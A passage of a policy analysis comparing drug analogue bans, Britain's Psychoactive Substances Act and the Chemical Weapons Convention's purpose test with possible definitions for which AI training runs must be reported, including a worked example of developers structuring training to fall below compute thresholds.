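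*Old Drugs and New Challenges*, another review, suggests that illegal drug makers had searched old research papers for drugs that the new bans didn't cover. The makers then began varying the nitazenes too. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* counts 30 nitazenes recently reported to the United Nations' early warning system.

The timing fits a move away from fentanyl variants, and *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* also associates the class bans with the rise of other opioids. This doesn't prove that the bans caused the change, since a shortage of Afghan heroin may have helped nitazenes spread in Britain. But a definition based on modifications to fentanyl cannot cover a drug that isn't derived from fentanyl. In 2019, some members of Congress proposed controlling opioids by the receptor they activate, which would have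 covered fentanyl variants, nitazenes and morphine.

### Banning an effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect in May 2016, covers any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that alters a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That would include beer and coffee, so the act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines, among other things. It bans production, import and supply, but generally not possession. Shops and websites could no longer openly sell "legal highs".

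*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examined the drugs that laboratories found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. It compared the dates of these findings with the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations drug controls. The data came from voluntary reports by more than 85 percent of coroners.

| New drugs found in deaths | Change in detections | Controls introduced around then |
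|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | From 114 in 2015 to about 40 a year afterwards | Chinese list in October 2015, British act in May 2016 |
| Synthetic cannabinoids, 2016 to 2018 | From 19 to 87 | British act already in force from May 2016 |
| Synthetic cannabinoids, 2021 to 2022 | From 112 to 14 | Chinese ban on whole chemical families in May 2021 |

Rock and colleagues conclude that controls in the country where the drugs were made had more effect than those in the country where people took them. The cannabinoid figures support this fairly well. Detections rose after the British act and collapsed after the Chinese ban. Missing reports probably don't explain the fall, because detections of ordinary cannabis hardly changed (511 in 2021 and 512 in 2022). The stimulant figures cannot show which country's law had more effect, because the two laws came into force seven months apart.

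The study is descriptive and uses no statistical tests because the controls came so close together. Laboratories also did not test all bodies for new drugs, especially in the early years. New drugs were only a small part of the problem. Among opioids, they made up 254 of 24,662 detections from 2013 to 2022.

Rock and colleagues also suggest that the British act pushed users of new stimulants back to cocaine, which may be deadlier. Cocaine detections rose from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022. But much of that rise might have happened without the act, because detections had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, from 232 to 502.

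A ban based on a substance's effect still requires evidence of that effect. In 2022 one of the deaths involved ADB-INACA, a chemical outside both countries' definitions of synthetic cannabinoid families. Nobody had yet shown that it was psychoactive, so Rock and colleagues did not count it as covered by the British act either.

### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It defines these to include every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, except where

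the intended purpose is permitted AND the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

The Convention's ban depends on what a toxic chemical is for, not on its molecular structure, so redesigning the molecule doesn't avoid the ban. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A water company can therefore buy chlorine by the tonne, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon when an army drops it on a town.

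The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. These determine most of the routine declarations that members must make to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and many of the OPCW's inspections. The ban itself is not limited to the scheduled chemicals.

| Group | Example | Where routine declarations start |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams a year at a research or medical site |
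| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s, with structures unlike those of the agents on the Convention's schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The general purpose criterion already banned it as a weapon, although it was not on the schedules. But a laboratory making a few kilograms was far below the 30-tonne reporting threshold for unlisted chemicals, so the routine rules did not require it to declare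 its production.

The convention requires members to declare any chemical weapons they possess, listed or not. That duty depends on the same purpose test as the ban, and a government hiding a weapons programme is unlikely to declare that purpose.

The Convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was structurally similar to the newly listed ones, and the Convention banned it even though it was not on the list.

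The long delay in listing these agents may have had a reasonable motive. Anyone can learn from a public schedule which chemical structures work as weapons, so listing a secret agent can help others make it. A regulator would run a similar risk by publishing a detailed description of a cheap way to train dangerous models.

### Applying these tests to training runs

A vague phrase causes less harm in a reporting law than in a criminal one, because an AI developer that isn't sure whether its model is covered can file a notice and carry on. The defendants in Forbes couldn't have protected themselves by filing a form. The tax regulation can therefore require a broad reading of "substantially similar", while a criminal court has to read it narrowly. This difference shrinks as penalties grow, and a developer facing a fine of $1 million a day needs nearly as much warning as a drug seller.

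Structural similarity would be an even worse test for AI than it is for drugs. Chemists argued about which part of AET mattered, but they were comparing fixed molecules. AI researchers have no agreed measure of structural similarity between models. Most leading language models are transformers, so nearly all of them would count as similar if their designs were compared.

Comparing parameters has the opposite fault. A developer can reorder the units inside many layers of a model, along with their connections, which changes the file but not the model's answers. A layer with n interchangeable units has n! possible orders, or more than 3.6 million for ten units.

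A rule modelled on the fentanyl definition would avoid this by covering models according to how they were made. It could cover any model produced from a reportable one by further training, merging, compression or distillation. The FRONTIER Act would use much the same method for shutdown orders. A rule of this kind would need to set a minimum amount of computation, or it would cover every copy that a hospital fine-tuned. It would also miss a strong model built from scratch by a better method, as the fentanyl definition missed the nitazenes.

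Purpose is a poor trigger for AI reporting because developers usually train general-purpose models for ordinary commercial reasons. The treaty's condition about quantities is more useful. A regulator can see, without knowing the developer's intent, that 10^26 operations are inconsistent with a small experiment, just as a tonne of sarin is inconsistent with medical research.

The table applies three of these tests to the worked example. The first covers models similar in both structure and abilities to a model trained with T operations, the second covers models made from a reportable one by a listed method, and the third is based on abilities alone.

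| Version | Similar structure and abilities | Made from a reportable model | Similar abilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | Arguable: no agreed measure of structure | Not reportable: the 0.8T model was below the limit | Reportable if tests show it |
| B: another company does the stage | Arguable, for the same reason | Not reportable, for the same reason | Reportable if tests show it |
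| C: distilled from an older model | Arguable, especially if the new model is much smaller | Reportable: the older model used 2T | Reportable if it kept the older model's abilities |

The second test covers Version C but misses Versions A and B. A count of cumulative compute handles A and B well but usually misses C. A law could combine the two tests without using the word "similar". A developer that reached the same abilities from scratch with 0.5T would still not have to report under either test. The third test could cover that model, but only after the developer had trained it.
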